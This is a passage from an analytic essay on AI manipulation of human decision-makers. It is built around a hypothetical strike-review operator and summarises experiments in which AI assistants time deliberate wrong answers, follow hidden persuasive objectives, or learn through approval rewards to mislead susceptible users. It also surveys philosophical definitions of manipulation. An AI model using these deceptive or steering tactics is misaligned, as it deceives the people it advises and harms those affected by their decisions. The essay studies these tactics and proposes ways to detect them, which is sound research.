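Participants rated the altered explanations about as highly as the standard ones for usefulness, transparency and several other qualities. Li and Yin take this as a sign that people generally didn't notice anything wrong. This evidence is indirect, because the survey didn't ask whether an explanation looked suspicious and each person saw only one kind. But the strike-review operator would also see only one explanation and have nothing to compare it with.

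Li and Yin also used the method to help people. This time they searched for explanations that would lead people to the decision reached by statistically combining human judgment with the AI system's, which was generally more accurate than either alone. Participants became significantly more accurate in three of the four tasks. The exception was the toxic text task, where they were already right more than 80 per cent of the time. The explanations that helped participants were no more faithful to the AI system's workings than the ones that made people discriminate.

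### A teammate that lies

A machine that gives false advice can keep doing damage only if people continue to believe it. In *Learning to Lie*, a study funded by the US Army Research Office, Musaffar, Gokhale and colleagues (2025) examined this problem with 75 university students in teams of three. Each team played 25 rounds of trivia with an AI assistant. In every round, the players answered alone, saw the assistant's answer, discussed it, and then divided points among themselves and the assistant according to whose answers they trusted. The team scored only the points it had given to those who were right.

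For the first ten rounds, the assistant did not try to mislead anyone and was right 75 per cent of the time. In the remaining fifteen, without the players' knowledge, it tried to lower the team's score. It predicted how the team's trust would change and used this to decide when to give a wrong answer. When it did, it sided with the player who had the best record so far and was wrong on that question, so a credible player supported the wrong answer.

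The researchers tried two ways of predicting trust. For twelve teams, the assistant used a cognitive model that kept running totals of right and wrong answers, much as the reverse-psychology simulations did. For thirteen teams, it used a machine-learned model fitted to records of how teams had divided their points.

Average scores fell in both groups, but the fall was statistically significant only with the machine-learned model (p < 0.01). With the cognitive model, a fall at least that large would occur about one time in eight even if the attack had no effect (p = 0.12). According to the paper's abstract, both attackers can effectively harm a team, but the results establish this only for the one using the machine-learned model.

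The difference between the two attackers was also significant (p < 0.05). The machine-learned model was better at predicting how teams would divide their points, but that may not be why its attacker did better. The two attackers also had somewhat different objectives, and one planned five rounds ahead while the other planned for the whole game.

The comparison with the first ten rounds also has weaknesses. Every team played those rounds first, so tiredness could have contributed to the fall. The difficulty of the questions, which the players chose themselves, could have contributed too. No team had an assistant that gave wrong answers at random moments for fifteen rounds, so the experiment can't separate the damage done by well-timed lies from the damage done by more frequent wrong answers.

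The players became suspicious of the assistant with the machine-learned model and gave steadily fewer points to the answers it backed as the game went on, though by then it had already done them a good deal of harm. They did not learn to rely more on their best player, perhaps because the assistant kept agreeing with that player's mistakes.

Musaffar and colleagues then gave several language models the teams' records and chat logs and asked them to divide the points instead. The models scored about as well as the students overall and also did significantly worse during the attack. A second machine that checks the first might not protect an operator if it is given the same misleading record.

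### Steering in conversation

Language models can respond to a person's objections as they arise, which a fixed display cannot do. Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, ran a randomised trial with 233 people to see how far this ability could lead people towards bad decisions. Each participant considered three hypothetical problems. For some these were purchases, such as a fitness tracker, and for others they were emotional problems, such as a conflict with a close friend. The researchers wrote four options for each problem, one best and three harmful in some way. A harmful purchase might be a product that probably did not exist, or a cheap device with a subscription that eventually broke the budget.

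Participants rated the options, talked to an AI agent for at least ten turns, and rated the options again. All the agents used GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI. The researchers instructed the neutral agent to act for the user's benefit. They gave the second agent a hidden objective, to persuade the participant to favor a particular harmful option, and instructed it to reason about the participant's beliefs, emotions and weak points before replying. The third agent had the same objective and instructions, plus a list of manipulation tactics from the psychological literature.

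| Agent | Purchases: moved to a harmful option | Purchases: moved towards the best option | Emotional problems: moved to a harmful option | Emotional problems: moved towards the best option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 28.3% | 31.7% | 12.8% | 28.2% |
| Hidden objective | 61.4% | 5.3% | 42.3% | 11.7% |
| Hidden objective and list of tactics | 59.6% | 4.4% | 41.5% | 13.0% |

Giving the agent a hidden objective more than doubled the share of harmful moves in decisions about purchases and more than tripled it in decisions about emotional problems. The paper's abstract gives different figures for purchases, 35.8 per cent with the neutral agent and 62.3 per cent with the agent that had only a hidden objective, which is a smaller but still large gap. Harmful moves include switches from one harmful option to another, so not everyone who made one had started with the best option.

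Giving the agent a list of tactics made almost no difference to people's decisions. Sabour and colleagues conclude that a hidden objective is enough to sway people. But the agent without the list was also instructed to reason about each person's weak points, so the trial does not show what effect a hidden objective would have on its own.

Even with the list, the third agent rarely made up information. In conversations about purchases, it did so in 3.9 per cent of its replies. It tried much more often to create pleasant feelings (29.8 per cent) or divert attention (23.1 per cent), and a rule against false statements would have caught little of this.

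Between 76 and 87 per cent of the people who talked to a manipulative agent described it as helpful. But when the researchers asked for general impressions of the shopping agents, without mentioning manipulation, 13 per cent of people who had met the second agent and 29 per cent of those who had met the third said it seemed to have its own motive. Nobody said this of the neutral agent. The tactics therefore seem to have made the third agent easier to notice without making it more effective. With emotional problems, at most 10 per cent of people in any group raised this suspicion.

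Participants made these hypothetical decisions from the point of view of an imaginary user, and changing a rating had no real consequences for them. People may give up a preference more easily when it isn't their own. An operator who hesitated over a strike would have her own reasons, and might hold on to them longer.

The models in the experiments by Williams and colleagues learned to mislead simulated users when rewarded only for approval, without the hidden objective that Sabour and colleagues gave their agents. The models still learned to single out the small minority of susceptible users when the researchers removed the description of those users as gullible, so the effect did not depend on such an obvious clue. Harmful behaviour also rose when the researchers repeated the training on the Gemma-2 models, the largest of which has 27 billion parameters.

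Training over conversations of up to ten steps did not produce significantly more harm than training over one or two. Williams and colleagues think this is because their training method became unstable, and they expect better methods to make long-term manipulation more effective. For evidence from real people, they cite a study by Wen and colleagues in which training language models on raters' approval led the models to mislead the raters about whether answers to factual and coding questions were correct.

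### People in general or this person

A machine's model of its operator would be most worrying if knowing that particular person made steering much more effective than knowing how people usually respond. Persuasion researchers disagree about how much more persuasive a message becomes when it is tailored to its reader. The experiments with people described here can't settle the question, because none compared the same kind of steering with and without information about the individual.

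Sabour and colleagues gave all three of their agents the participant's scores on a short personality test. They expected personalisation to make the agents more effective, and argued that existing AI systems can estimate a user's personality well enough. But the neutral agent had the scores too, so comparing the agents does not isolate the effect of the scores.

General models were enough for some effects. Li and Yin's network represented participants as a group, and the adversary in the attention game had no information about who was playing. In the other two games that Dezfouli and colleagues designed, the adversary adapted to each player, but only based on the player's actions so far in the game. In one simulation, the player tended to return to the target square after trying the other one and winning nothing. The adversary assigned rewards to the other square at those moments, when the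 player was unlikely to choose it.

This suggests that an operator's personality may be less useful to model than a record of what the operator did after each kind of display, which is closer to what the adversary used in those games. The record should matter most when people respond in opposite ways, as the simulated therapy users did when encouraged to use drugs.

### From students and online workers to a trained operator

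The people in these experiments were students, online workers and other volunteers, and none was making a military decision. Security research adds little evidence about people making such decisions. In *Position*, Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2025) examined a list of 9,275 papers from 2021 to 2025 on adversarial attacks, which are inputs designed to make AI systems fail. They judged that only nine dealt meaningfully with the people who use those systems. They searched by keyword and compared abstracts automatically before checking papers by hand, so they may have missed some, and such a list would mostly exclude research on persuasion.

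Fan and colleagues also reviewed what makes people rely on AI advice. People defer less when they are confident in their own judgment, and they tend to be more confident in areas they know well. They inspect advice more closely when mistakes would be serious and they have time, but under tight deadlines they tend to follow it, even when the stakes are high. A trained operator with ten minutes for each proposal might therefore resist steering better than the students did, but might not with only a few seconds.

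A machine that misleads people too often can also lose its influence over them, because they stop listening when they catch it making obvious mistakes. Fan and colleagues simulated this and found that attacking more often did not always do more damage, and that a few attacks timed to moments of high trust could do more. They did not test this on people, though it fits the steady loss of trust in the trivia teams.

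Those teams learned after every round who had been right. Musaffar and colleagues point out that their attacker also depended on this feedback, and they consider the attack largely ineffective in the real world, where outcomes are often delayed or ambiguous. But they also suggest that the harm could be greater without immediate feedback, because people would take longer to discover that the machine was misleading them.

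Both points apply to the strike-review case. The operator may never find out whether the man in the parked car was a combatant, so she would have little reason to stop trusting the machine. A machine scored on correct decisions would also have little to learn from, but one scored on approvals would get feedback as soon as she pressed the button. It might not need a long record of decisions either. Li and Yin's network for toxic text learned from 630 decisions, 15 from each of 42 people.

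## What separates manipulation from persuasion?

The experiments show that machines can steer people, but not all steering is manipulation. A good trial lawyer also predicts how jurors will react and adapts her argument to them, and most people would call that persuasion. *The Ethics of Manipulation*, Robert Noggle's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2018, substantially revised March 2026), lists ten everyday tactics that people could reasonably call manipulative, including guilt trips, nagging, exaggeration, peer pressure and making someone doubt her own judgment. Philosophers have struggled to say what such different tactics have in common, and most definitions leave some of them out.

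### Bypassing reason and hiding the influence

Rational persuasion works through a person's reasoning, but manipulation need not bypass that reasoning completely. If subliminal advertising were as powerful as people imagine, a message flashed too briefly to notice could make someone buy a drink without thinking about it at all. That would clearly be manipulation, but none of Noggle's ten tactics avoids a person's thinking so completely, so a definition modelled on this case would exclude all of them.

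Manipulators don't always bypass or impair their targets' reasoning. Gorin (2014), in *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?*, gives the example of a candidate who privately doubts that God exists but quotes Scripture to religious voters. He needs them to reason, because he wants them to conclude that he shares their values. In another of Gorin's examples, a doctor wants a ninety-year-old patient to turn down a treatment. He truthfully tells her that 10 per cent of patients do not survive it, instead of telling her that 90 per cent do, and she decides that it is too risky. He exploits a bias she already had and does nothing to impair her reasoning.

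A more promising version is that the manipulator hides the influence. The political theorist Alan Ware argued in 1981 that the target of manipulation either doesn't know or doesn't understand how someone is affecting her choices. *Manipulation in Politics* (Noggle, 2021) notes that one of his examples was withholding information.

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019) give the best-known definition of this kind in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*. They define manipulation as intentionally and covertly influencing someone's decision by exploiting weaknesses in how she decides. The influence is covert if she isn't aware of it and couldn't easily discover it by trying to work out what was affecting her. People usually know when someone is persuading or coercing them, whereas someone who later discovers that a friend manipulated her feels played.

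The definition also mentions weaknesses, so it may not cover every influence that people fail to notice. Susser and his colleagues don't consider nutrition labels manipulative, because labels encourage people to stop and think. They think putting healthier food at eye level in a cafeteria is plausibly manipulative, because it is meant to work without people noticing, but they add that the benefits might justify it.

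The main difficulty with defining manipulation as hidden influence is that some manipulation is open. A child who nags her parents for ice cream hides neither her method nor her aim. Susser and colleagues reply that open temptation or guilt-tripping is usually a failed attempt at hidden manipulation, and that people can take an influence into account if they know about it. This reply is reasonable for guilt trips, which often work less well once the target recognises them. It is much less convincing for nagging, because the child isn't trying to hide anything and her parents may give in precisely because they know she won't stop. Other philosophers have suggested that only the manipulator's intention must be hidden, but the child's intention is obvious too.

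### Interfering with a person's response to her reasons

A person can reason carefully and still go wrong because someone has tampered with what she is reasoning about. Massimo Renzo, a philosopher at King's College London, argued in 2025 that a manipulator intentionally interferes with someone's efforts to respond to her reasons. As a result, she either fails to do what she has reason to do or does it for the wrong reason. The manipulator relies on her reasoning to produce the act he wants. Gorin similarly defined manipulation in 2018 as influence that deliberately fails to track reasons. A manipulator of this kind says something because it will work, whether or not it is a good reason.

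*Manipulation and liability to defensive harm* (Renzo, 2021) describes a case close to strike review. Al dislikes Clint, so he gives Bianca overwhelming but misleading evidence that Clint is about to set off a bomb that will kill many innocent people. Bianca reasonably concludes that she has a duty to kill Clint. In another version, Al collected his evidence with care and sincerely but mistakenly believes it.

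Bianca cannot tell the two versions apart, and she reasons equally well in both. Renzo even accepts that she is equally responsible for her choice in both. One version is manipulation because Al set out to mislead her. So to find out whether a machine had manipulated an operator, an investigator would have to examine how the machine selected the evidence as well as how the operator reasoned.

Noggle objects to such definitions because "reasons" can mean several things. An example from Gorin shows why this matters. Jacques believes that life would be pointless without God, and his cousin James will inherit his money. James presents the best arguments he can find against God's existence, hoping that Jacques will kill himself, and Jacques does. Jacques reasoned correctly from his own beliefs, but he made a terrible mistake given the reasons he really had.

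The same ambiguity arises when a machine hides the courtyard footage from the strike-review operator. She is right to approve the strike given the evidence on her screen, which makes the man 86 per cent likely to be a combatant, but she should refuse given all the evidence the machine holds, which puts the figure at 60 per cent. If the man really is a combatant, she has approved a strike on the right person without good enough grounds. The evidence the machine holds is the most sensible standard for her job, because she cannot know the facts directly and the machine controls what is on the screen.

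Gorin also imagines a man who gives a woman sensible advice and sound arguments for two months so that she will later believe an outrageous lie. He has to leave the country before he can tell it. Gorin thinks the man was manipulating her all along, although everything he told her was true and useful. Gorin's later definition fits this case, because the man chose his advice for its effect. Renzo's definition fits less well, because the woman had good reason for everything she did, unless the planned lie counts as part of the same act. An adaptive machine could behave like this man by choosing evidence well for weeks to gain an operator's trust and then exploiting that trust.

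### Trickery

Noggle's *Manipulative Actions* (1996) compares manipulating a person to operating a machine with three levers: beliefs, desires and emotions. People try to meet certain standards for each. A belief should be true, for example, and an emotion should suit the situation. Noggle adds that attention should go to whatever matters most for the choice. On this account, manipulating someone means trying to make her fall short of these standards. Shakespeare's Iago is the classic example, because he leads Othello into false beliefs, unwarranted suspicion and irrational jealousy.

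Claudia Mills proposed in 1995 that a manipulator offers "bad reasons, disguised as good," and knows that they are bad. Anne Barnhill added in 2014 that the resulting mistakes are typically not in the manipulated person's self-interest. This addition suits advertising better than strike review, where the operator's mistake is most likely to harm the man in the car.

In most of these definitions, what counts as a mistake depends on the influencer's own standards, which makes them fairly easy to apply to an adaptive machine. If a machine calculates a 60 per cent chance but arranges the evidence so that the operator arrives at 86 per cent, it leads her to a belief that is wrong by its own calculation. If it calculates 86 per cent because of a faulty sensor and tells her so, it misinforms her but does not trick her. Some philosophers prefer an objective standard, under which the faulty sensor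 case might also count as tricking her.

Mills wrote that a manipulator treats reasons as "causal levers" and cares only whether they work. Gorin thinks she overlooked a consequence of this account, which is that a manipulator will give good reasons when those work best. In one of Gorin's examples, a presidential candidate cares only about cutting greenhouse gas emissions, which most of her voters oppose. She adopts whatever other policies are popular, argues for them persuasively and wins. Even if those policies are the right ones, Gorin thinks she has manipulated her voters.

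Treating manipulation as trickery also leaves out emotional blackmail, peer pressure and nagging. Parents who give in to a child's pressure and buy ice cream know what they are doing, and the child hasn't given them any false belief.

### Pressure

Pressure explains these cases much better. In their 1986 book on informed consent, Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King imagined a physician who makes clear that he will be upset if his patient doesn't take a drug. She isn't convinced she needs it, but she feels intimidated and takes it to stay on good terms with him. She could refuse, so this isn't coercion, but he hasn't persuaded her either. On this view, persuasion applies no pressure, coercion applies more than anyone could reasonably expect a person to resist, and manipulation falls in between.

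The pressure account has the opposite problem from the trickery account, because it leaves out some tricks. Someone who hides a document puts no pressure on the target, who can still choose whatever she likes without added penalty. Noggle points out that most philosophers who discuss pressure claim only that some manipulation works this way, so this example doesn't refute them. But it does show that pressure cannot be the whole difference between manipulation and persuasion.

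Pressure also seems acceptable sometimes. If an attack will reach friendly troops in two minutes, a repeated warning puts heavy pressure on an operator, but it gives her information she needs.

### Deception or weakness

A definition of manipulation could allow for both trickery and pressure. Joel Rudinow tried this in 1978, starting with deception, pressure and playing on a supposed weakness. He then decided that pressure is manipulative only when it plays on a weakness that the manipulator thinks will prevent the target from resisting, so Rudinow's final definition mentions only deception and playing on a weakness.

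In Rudinow's main example, a man named Smith wants a psychiatric clinic to admit him for the night. When the admitting officer refuses, he climbs a water tower and makes a scene. The police talk him down, bring him to the clinic and recommend that the officer admit him, which she does. Smith has tricked the police into thinking he might kill himself. He has left the officer with no real alternative, but he hasn't tricked her. Noggle compares the first tactic to a trick and the second to a trap. An adaptive machine could also set a trap, by holding back a doubtful proposal until the operator no longer has time to ask for another drone pass.

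Defining manipulation as trickery or pressure covers more cases, but it doesn't explain why the two belong together. To explain this, Noggle argued in 2025 that both work by inducing a mistake. Trickery gives the target a faulty belief or emotion, and pressure gets her to act against her own better judgment. This account would fit an operator who still thinks a strike is wrong but approves it because she is worn out. It fits less well if the parents sensibly decide that a quiet afternoon is worth the price of an ice cream.

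Cohen, a philosopher who published a book on manipulation in 2025, argues that people call an influence manipulative when it resembles operating a mechanism. He thinks no combination of persuasion, deception and coercion explains manipulation. Features such as secrecy, effects the target doesn't want and the use of psychological weaknesses strengthen the resemblance, but no fixed set of them is necessary. If he is right, there is no sharp boundary between manipulation and other influence.

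*Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, an essay on designing safe AI, argues that people's ordinary distinction between guidance and manipulation is deeply incoherent because it depends on mistaken intuitions about free will. Even if that is right, designers still have to decide which displays an operator should see. Barnhill has suggested that, for many practical purposes, agreeing on a definition matters less than identifying the feature of an influence that worries people and asking whether that feature is really a problem.

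### Five versions of the strike-review case

The definitions lead to different answers in five versions of the strike-review case. In each version, the machine has the intercepted call and the courtyard footage. Together these make it 60 per cent likely that the man is a combatant, but the operator approves a strike only when the likelihood is above 80 per cent.

One machine aims to inform her. It shows her both reports and waits to do so until her workload is low enough for her to read them properly. The other four aim for approval:

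- One shows her the call and hides the footage.
- One shows her both reports and recommends rejection, because it predicts that she distrusts it and will do the opposite.
- One shows her both reports, but sends the proposal back with an alert each time she rejects it, until she gives in.
- One puts the call at the top of the screen and the footage two clicks away. A notice tells her that it chose this order because her past reviews suggest it will lead her to approve, and that the footage points the other way.

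These verdicts treat the machine's objective as if it were an intention. But Michael Klenk argues in *Interpersonal Manipulation* that a manipulator need only be negligent about whether the influence reveals reasons to the person being influenced.

| What the machine does | Hidden influence | Interference with reasons | Trickery | Pressure | Deception or weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waits until she can read both reports | No. She may not notice the timing, but it exploits no weakness. | No. It helps her weigh the evidence. | No | No | No |
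| Hides the footage | Yes. She cannot easily find out that it exists. | Yes, if her reasons include the evidence the machine holds. | Yes. She ends up at 86 per cent when the machine calculates 60. | No. She can refuse at no cost. | Yes. It deceives her about the evidence. |
| Recommends rejection to get approval | Yes. She sees the advice but not its purpose. | Yes. She treats the advice as evidence about the man, which it isn't. | Yes for Noggle, but unclear for Mills. | No | Yes. It deceives her and plays on her distrust. |
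| Repeats alerts until she approves | No. She notices every one. | Yes. She approves to stop the alerts, not because of the evidence. | Not in the older versions. Yes in Noggle's 2025 version, if she acts against her own judgment. | Yes. Every refusal brings another alert. | Yes, if it relies on a weakness such as tiredness. |
| Tailors the display and tells her | No. The notice explains the influence. | Only if she cannot correct for it. | Probably not. The notice tells her what would correct her belief. | No | Possibly. The order may still play on a weakness. |

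The machine that recommends rejection is a difficult case for Mills because its advice is good. If the probability that the target is a combatant is 60 per cent, the operator should reject the strike by her own standard. Suppose she distrusts the machine so much that she thinks it recommends rejection three times as often for combatants as for other people. She then multiplies the odds by 3, from 3:2 to 9:2, or 82 per cent, and approves the strike. The machine has given her a correct recommendation and two true reports, yet led her to a decision that the evidence doesn't support.

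Telling someone about an influence makes it less manipulative only if she can use the information, so the verdict on the open machine depends on how much information its notice gives her. If the notice said only "this display is personalised for you", she would not know to look for anything. She might read only the call and approve, just as she would if the machine had hidden the footage. The fuller notice tells her to look for the footage before she decides. Even then, the order of the display might affect her more than she realises, and she might not have time for the extra clicks.

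### A skilled human persuader

Suppose a senior analyst who has worked beside the operator for years knows that she gives too much weight to intercepted calls, so he shows her the footage first to make sure she considers it properly. He has predicted her response and adapted to it, but few people would say that he manipulated her. Many would say so if he had presented the call first to get her approval. He predicts her response equally well in both cases, so prediction cannot be the difference between persuasion and manipulation, whether a person or a machine makes it.

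The purpose of the adaptation may better distinguish manipulation from persuasion. Noggle summarises conditions proposed by the political theorist Keith Dowding under which an attempt to convince someone is not manipulative. The persuader must offer reasons that persuade him too, and he must want both of them to find the truth or reach a real agreement, which includes being willing to change his own mind. The analyst who puts the footage first could meet both conditions, but the one who wants an approval whatever the evidence shows could not.

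A person can want a particular outcome without manipulating anyone. An analyst may be convinced that a strike is wrong and argue hard against it while still showing the operator everything. He manipulates her when he lets the outcome he wants determine what she sees. An engineer could test a machine for this by changing the evidence and keeping everything else the same. For example, the engineer could replace footage of a man playing with children with footage of him loading weapons, and check whether the machine moves it to the top. A machine that shows such footage only when it supports a strike is selecting evidence for an outcome.

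The same test applies to pressure. A reminder that stops when the operator makes either decision only prompts her to decide. An alert that stops when she approves but returns when she rejects pushes her towards approval. The alert hides nothing, but like the hidden footage, it serves a fixed outcome. The test doesn't separate manipulation from coercion, since a threat also serves a fixed outcome, but it does separate both from rational persuasion.

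The machine has to put one of the reports first, but that doesn't justify choosing the order that gets approvals. Some defenders of nudges would object that choosing the order isn't manipulative, because the machine cannot avoid influencing the operator. Noggle answers this in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy with the example of a man on a crowded subway train. He cannot help bumping into other passengers, but that doesn't entitle him to bump a rival for the same job out of the door just as it closes.

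Whether the operator could detect the influence also matters, but it isn't enough to separate manipulation from persuasion. She may never notice that a machine waits for her workload to fall, which does her no harm, but repeated alerts may wear her down even though she notices every one. Dowding and Oprea propose a "hypothetical disclosure test" to measure how manipulative an influence is. If the machine in the strike-review case told her exactly what it was doing, hiding the footage and recommending rejection to get an approval would both stop working. Waiting for a quiet moment would work just as well as before, but so might the repeated alerts, so the test is better at identifying trickery than pressure.

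The operator can also answer the analyst back. If she asks about the footage, he may realise that he has overlooked something and change his recommendation. A fixed display cannot do this. A language model can reply to her, but conversation alone doesn't make its influence fair, since the agents with hidden objectives in the trial by Sabour and colleagues also held conversations. Her answers must be able to change what the machine recommends. An engineer could test this by giving it a good objection and seeing whether the recommendation changes. Being able to answer back is a safeguard against manipulation, but its absence doesn't show that manipulation is happening, because a written report can persuade her honestly without answering questions.

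Persuasion becomes manipulation mainly when the influencer chooses what the target sees, or how hard she must resist, based on a desired outcome instead of what the evidence supports. This definition is incomplete, because a defence lawyer also selects evidence for an outcome without manipulating the jury. The jurors know whose side she is on, and a prosecutor will present the rest of the evidence. The machine with the full notice is similar if the operator has time to look at the footage. Detection and the chance to answer back matter most in such cases, where the influencer openly takes a side.

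### Scale, memory and speed

A sceptic could say that an adaptive machine only does what salespeople and politicians have always done, but remembers more and persists longer. Susser and colleagues write that digital systems have two advantages: they can collect enough information about people to find each person's particular weaknesses, and, unlike a billboard, they can change what they show in real time. *Online Manipulation* (2018), an earlier paper by the same three authors, argues that information technology makes manipulation significantly easier and its effects potentially more debilitating. These are differences of degree, and the sceptic is right that they don't create a new kind of influence. Hiding the footage, for example, is manipulation whether a machine or an analyst does it.

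But differences of degree can weaken the safeguards that people have against one another. Over several years, the operator may learn that a particular analyst always pushes for approval, and start checking his work. She would find it harder to learn this about a machine that can change its layout after every review and stores all of her decisions, when she remembers only some of them.

Scale also weakens second opinions. Suppose two operators review each proposal separately, and each wrongly approves one doubtful proposal in ten. If their mistakes are independent, both will approve only one in a hundred. But if the same machine selects the evidence for both and hides the footage, two operators who reason like the one in the example will both approve every time. A dishonest analyst could also mislead two colleagues, but he would have to reach both of them, and either might ask someone else.

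## Can a machine manipulate if it has no intentions?

Most definitions of manipulation, including those of Susser and colleagues and of Renzo, refer to what the influencer intends. The machine in the strike-review case is software that raises a score. If it has no intentions, these definitions lead to an awkward argument:

1. Manipulating someone requires an intention.
2. The machine has no intentions.
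3. Therefore the machine cannot manipulate the operator, however much it affects what she decides.

The conclusion that a machine without intentions cannot manipulate is hard to accept. A colleague who hid the courtyard footage to get an approval would clearly be manipulating the operator, and a machine that hides it leaves her with the same evidence and the same mistaken confidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a civilian example, in which an algorithm tests variations of a website and keeps those that increase purchases or votes for a candidate. The algorithm could end up with influences that people would call manipulation if a person had chosen them deliberately.

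The claim that manipulation requires an intention can mean two things, according to *Online manipulation: Charting the field* (Jongepier and Klenk, 2022). The general requirement is that a manipulator must be capable of acting intentionally. The specific requirement is that the manipulator must have a particular intention, such as making someone violate a norm of belief.

The specific requirement seems too strong even for people. The philosopher Kate Manne describes a woman named Joan who gives extravagant gifts to relatives who she thinks pay her too little attention. The gifts are plausibly a manipulative attempt to make them feel guilty, although Joan doesn't consciously intend this. But Joan can act intentionally, so her case doesn't show that a machine can manipulate. The argument about machines depends only on the general requirement.

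Jongepier and Klenk illustrate the appeal of that requirement with an example from the philosopher Marcia Baron. Someone apologises for manipulating a friend and adds that she didn't mean to and didn't realise she was doing it. The apology sounds strange because people don't seem to manipulate each other by accident. Baron's own requirement is fairly weak, though. The manipulator must aim to get someone to do what he wants and be reckless about how he does it, but he need not be aware of that aim.

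### Intentions of designers and commanders

Sometimes the person using the machine has the intention. If a commander tells developers to use whatever display gets the operator to approve more often, he is using the machine to manipulate the operator. The machine may make his manipulation more effective, but it doesn't have to intend anything.

This reply fails when steering arises from training and nobody wanted it. The developers of the machine that learned to show the intercepted call first in 92 per cent of proposals may have only wanted a layout that operators liked. Williams and colleagues trained language models that learned to single out susceptible users without being instructed to.

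The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests a looser version, in which a machine is manipulative if its designer didn't take enough care to prevent manipulation. This would cover machines whose developers reward approvals and never check what the machines have learned. But suppose two companies train identical machines. One does no testing, while the other runs every available test and finds nothing wrong. Both machines then hide the footage. By this standard, only the careless company's machine manipulates its operator, although both operators see the same screen. The difference in care matters when assigning blame to the companies, but it is a strange basis for deciding whether an operator was manipulated.

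### Intention as a pattern of choice

Some researchers reject the claim that machines have no intentions. They define intention by its role in an agent's choices, so a machine could have intentions without consciousness. In *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024), Ward and colleagues connect intention with an agent's reasons for its decision. Their definition includes instrumental goals, which an agent brings about as a means to something else. For an agent to intend an outcome, their causal diagrams must show that the agent can influence the outcome and that the outcome influences the agent's utility, the score it tries to maximise.

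Suppose the strike-review machine earns a point whenever the operator approves. The display influences her decision and her decision influences the score, so the approval meets both conditions. Her belief that the man is 86 per cent likely to be a combatant also meets both, because the display produces the belief and the belief leads to the approval. The man's death meets only one, because the display influences whether he dies, but the machine gets its point when she presses the button and keeps it even if the missile misses. By this standard, the machine could intend to mislead her and get her approval without intending to kill him.

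These conditions show what the machine could intend, but not whether it hid the footage for that reason. One test is to suppose that it earns the point whatever she decides. If it hid the footage only to get an approval, it would then have no reason to prefer that display. If it still hid the footage every time, something else would be the cause, perhaps a rule that limits her to one report.

*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) reviews other definitions of machine intention. One, which co-author Henry Ashton based on criminal law, is that a system intends a result if it has alternatives, can observe when the result occurs, foresees that its action will cause the result, and benefits from it. The strike-review machine intends the operator's approval by this definition. It could have shown her both reports, it registers when she approves, its model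 predicts that she will approve if she sees only the call, and it earns a point when she does.

The condition about foresight is harder to apply to a machine that makes no such prediction. In the layout example, training simply made one layout more common. Carroll and colleagues note that language models and some other systems have no readily accessible model of the world, so it is hard to establish what they foresee. A test based on behaviour might work better. Carroll and colleagues cite Kenton and colleagues, who define agents, roughly, as systems that would adapt their behaviour if their actions influenced the world differently.

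Suppose the operators' habits reverse after those ten rounds of training, so that they approve 55 per cent of proposals when the call comes first and 70 per cent when the footage does. If training continues, the two layouts become equally common after ten more rounds, and the footage comes first 92 per cent of the time after twenty. If the developers stop training before the habits reverse, the machine keeps showing the call first. By this test, the machine and its training process together behave like an agent seeking approvals, but the finished machine alone does not.

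A sceptic could object that these are intentions in name only, since by the same standard a chess program intends to capture a queen. Ward and colleagues acknowledge that attributing intentions to artificial agents is contentious, and Carroll and colleagues say that their use of the word implies nothing about a system's moral status. Such an intention is enough for manipulation if definitions mention intention only to exclude accidents, because it separates a systematic pattern from a chance event. It probably isn't enough if they mention intention to identify someone who deserves blame.

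### Indifference to reasons

On Klenk's account in *Interpersonal Manipulation*, manipulation does not require an intention to mislead. He argues that a manipulator chooses a method of influence because it is effective, whereas a persuader chooses one because it helps the other person see her reasons, and would choose another if it didn't. The manipulator may give good reasons when they work, but would drop them if something else worked better. Klenk compares this to bullshitting in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense, which means speaking without regard for the truth.

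Klenk was writing about people, but his description fits an optimising machine well. The steering formula includes the operator's predicted action and the reward for it, but nothing about whether the display helps her understand the evidence. An engineer could check this by comparing two displays for which the machine predicts the same number of approvals, but one of which is much more informative to the operator. A steering machine would score the two equally, whereas an informing machine would score the more informative one higher.

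This account may seem to count too much as manipulation. Suppose that on another night all the evidence supports a strike, and the machine shows the operator everything because that gets the strike approved. She sees good reasons and makes a sound decision. By Klenk's definition, the machine still manipulates her, because it would have chosen a less informative display if that had worked better. The definition also seems to cover a person who dresses up for a job interview to make a good impression.

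Klenk replies that manipulation is not always wrong. He thinks it is wrong only when the norms of a situation call for persuasion, so couples can sometimes innocently manipulate each other, and parents their young children. The norms of strike review clearly call for persuasion, since the operator's job is to weigh the evidence. The machine's conduct is also objectionable on the night when it shows her everything, since she is well informed only because the evidence happened to favour the decision that the machine gets points for.

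If indifference alone were enough for manipulation, Klenk's account would class far too many things as manipulative. A console that lists reports in the order they arrive is also indifferent to whether they reveal reasons, but it doesn't favour any decision, so it isn't manipulative. The account therefore still needs something like an aim, which in a machine would be its objective.

Jongepier and Klenk raise the further difficulty of whether a manipulator must be capable of following norms of care. A person, unlike a falling rock, can be negligent because she could have taken more care. An adaptive machine is somewhere in between, since it cannot decide to take care but would select different displays if its designers rewarded it for informing the operator.

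### The effect on the operator

Another possibility is to define manipulation by what happens to the person being influenced. Werner (2024), in *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation*, shows why the influencer's own view is a poor standard. He criticises Noggle's 1996 account, which relies on the influencer's idea of what is right for the other person.

Werner imagines a man named Egon who is convinced that other people's beliefs and feelings are ideal when they serve his interests. When Egon lies to people or plays on their emotions, he moves them towards what he considers their ideal state. According to Noggle's account, he therefore never manipulates them. Werner thinks this is backwards, because the more self-centred an influencer is, the less likely his influence is to count as manipulation.

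A machine trained only on approvals resembles Egon. The machine that learned a layout, for example, never calculates how likely the man is to be a combatant. Its only standard is the approval rate, and an operator who approves everything meets it perfectly.

Its developers could not solve this by renaming the approval rate "operator accuracy". Werner gives a similar example of a supposed biography of David Hume that matches nothing in Hume's life. The title doesn't make the book about Hume. Similarly, an influencer's beliefs about what is good for someone may not really be about that person. Werner adds that people can hardly tell when someone is manipulating them if the only standard is in the influencer's mind.

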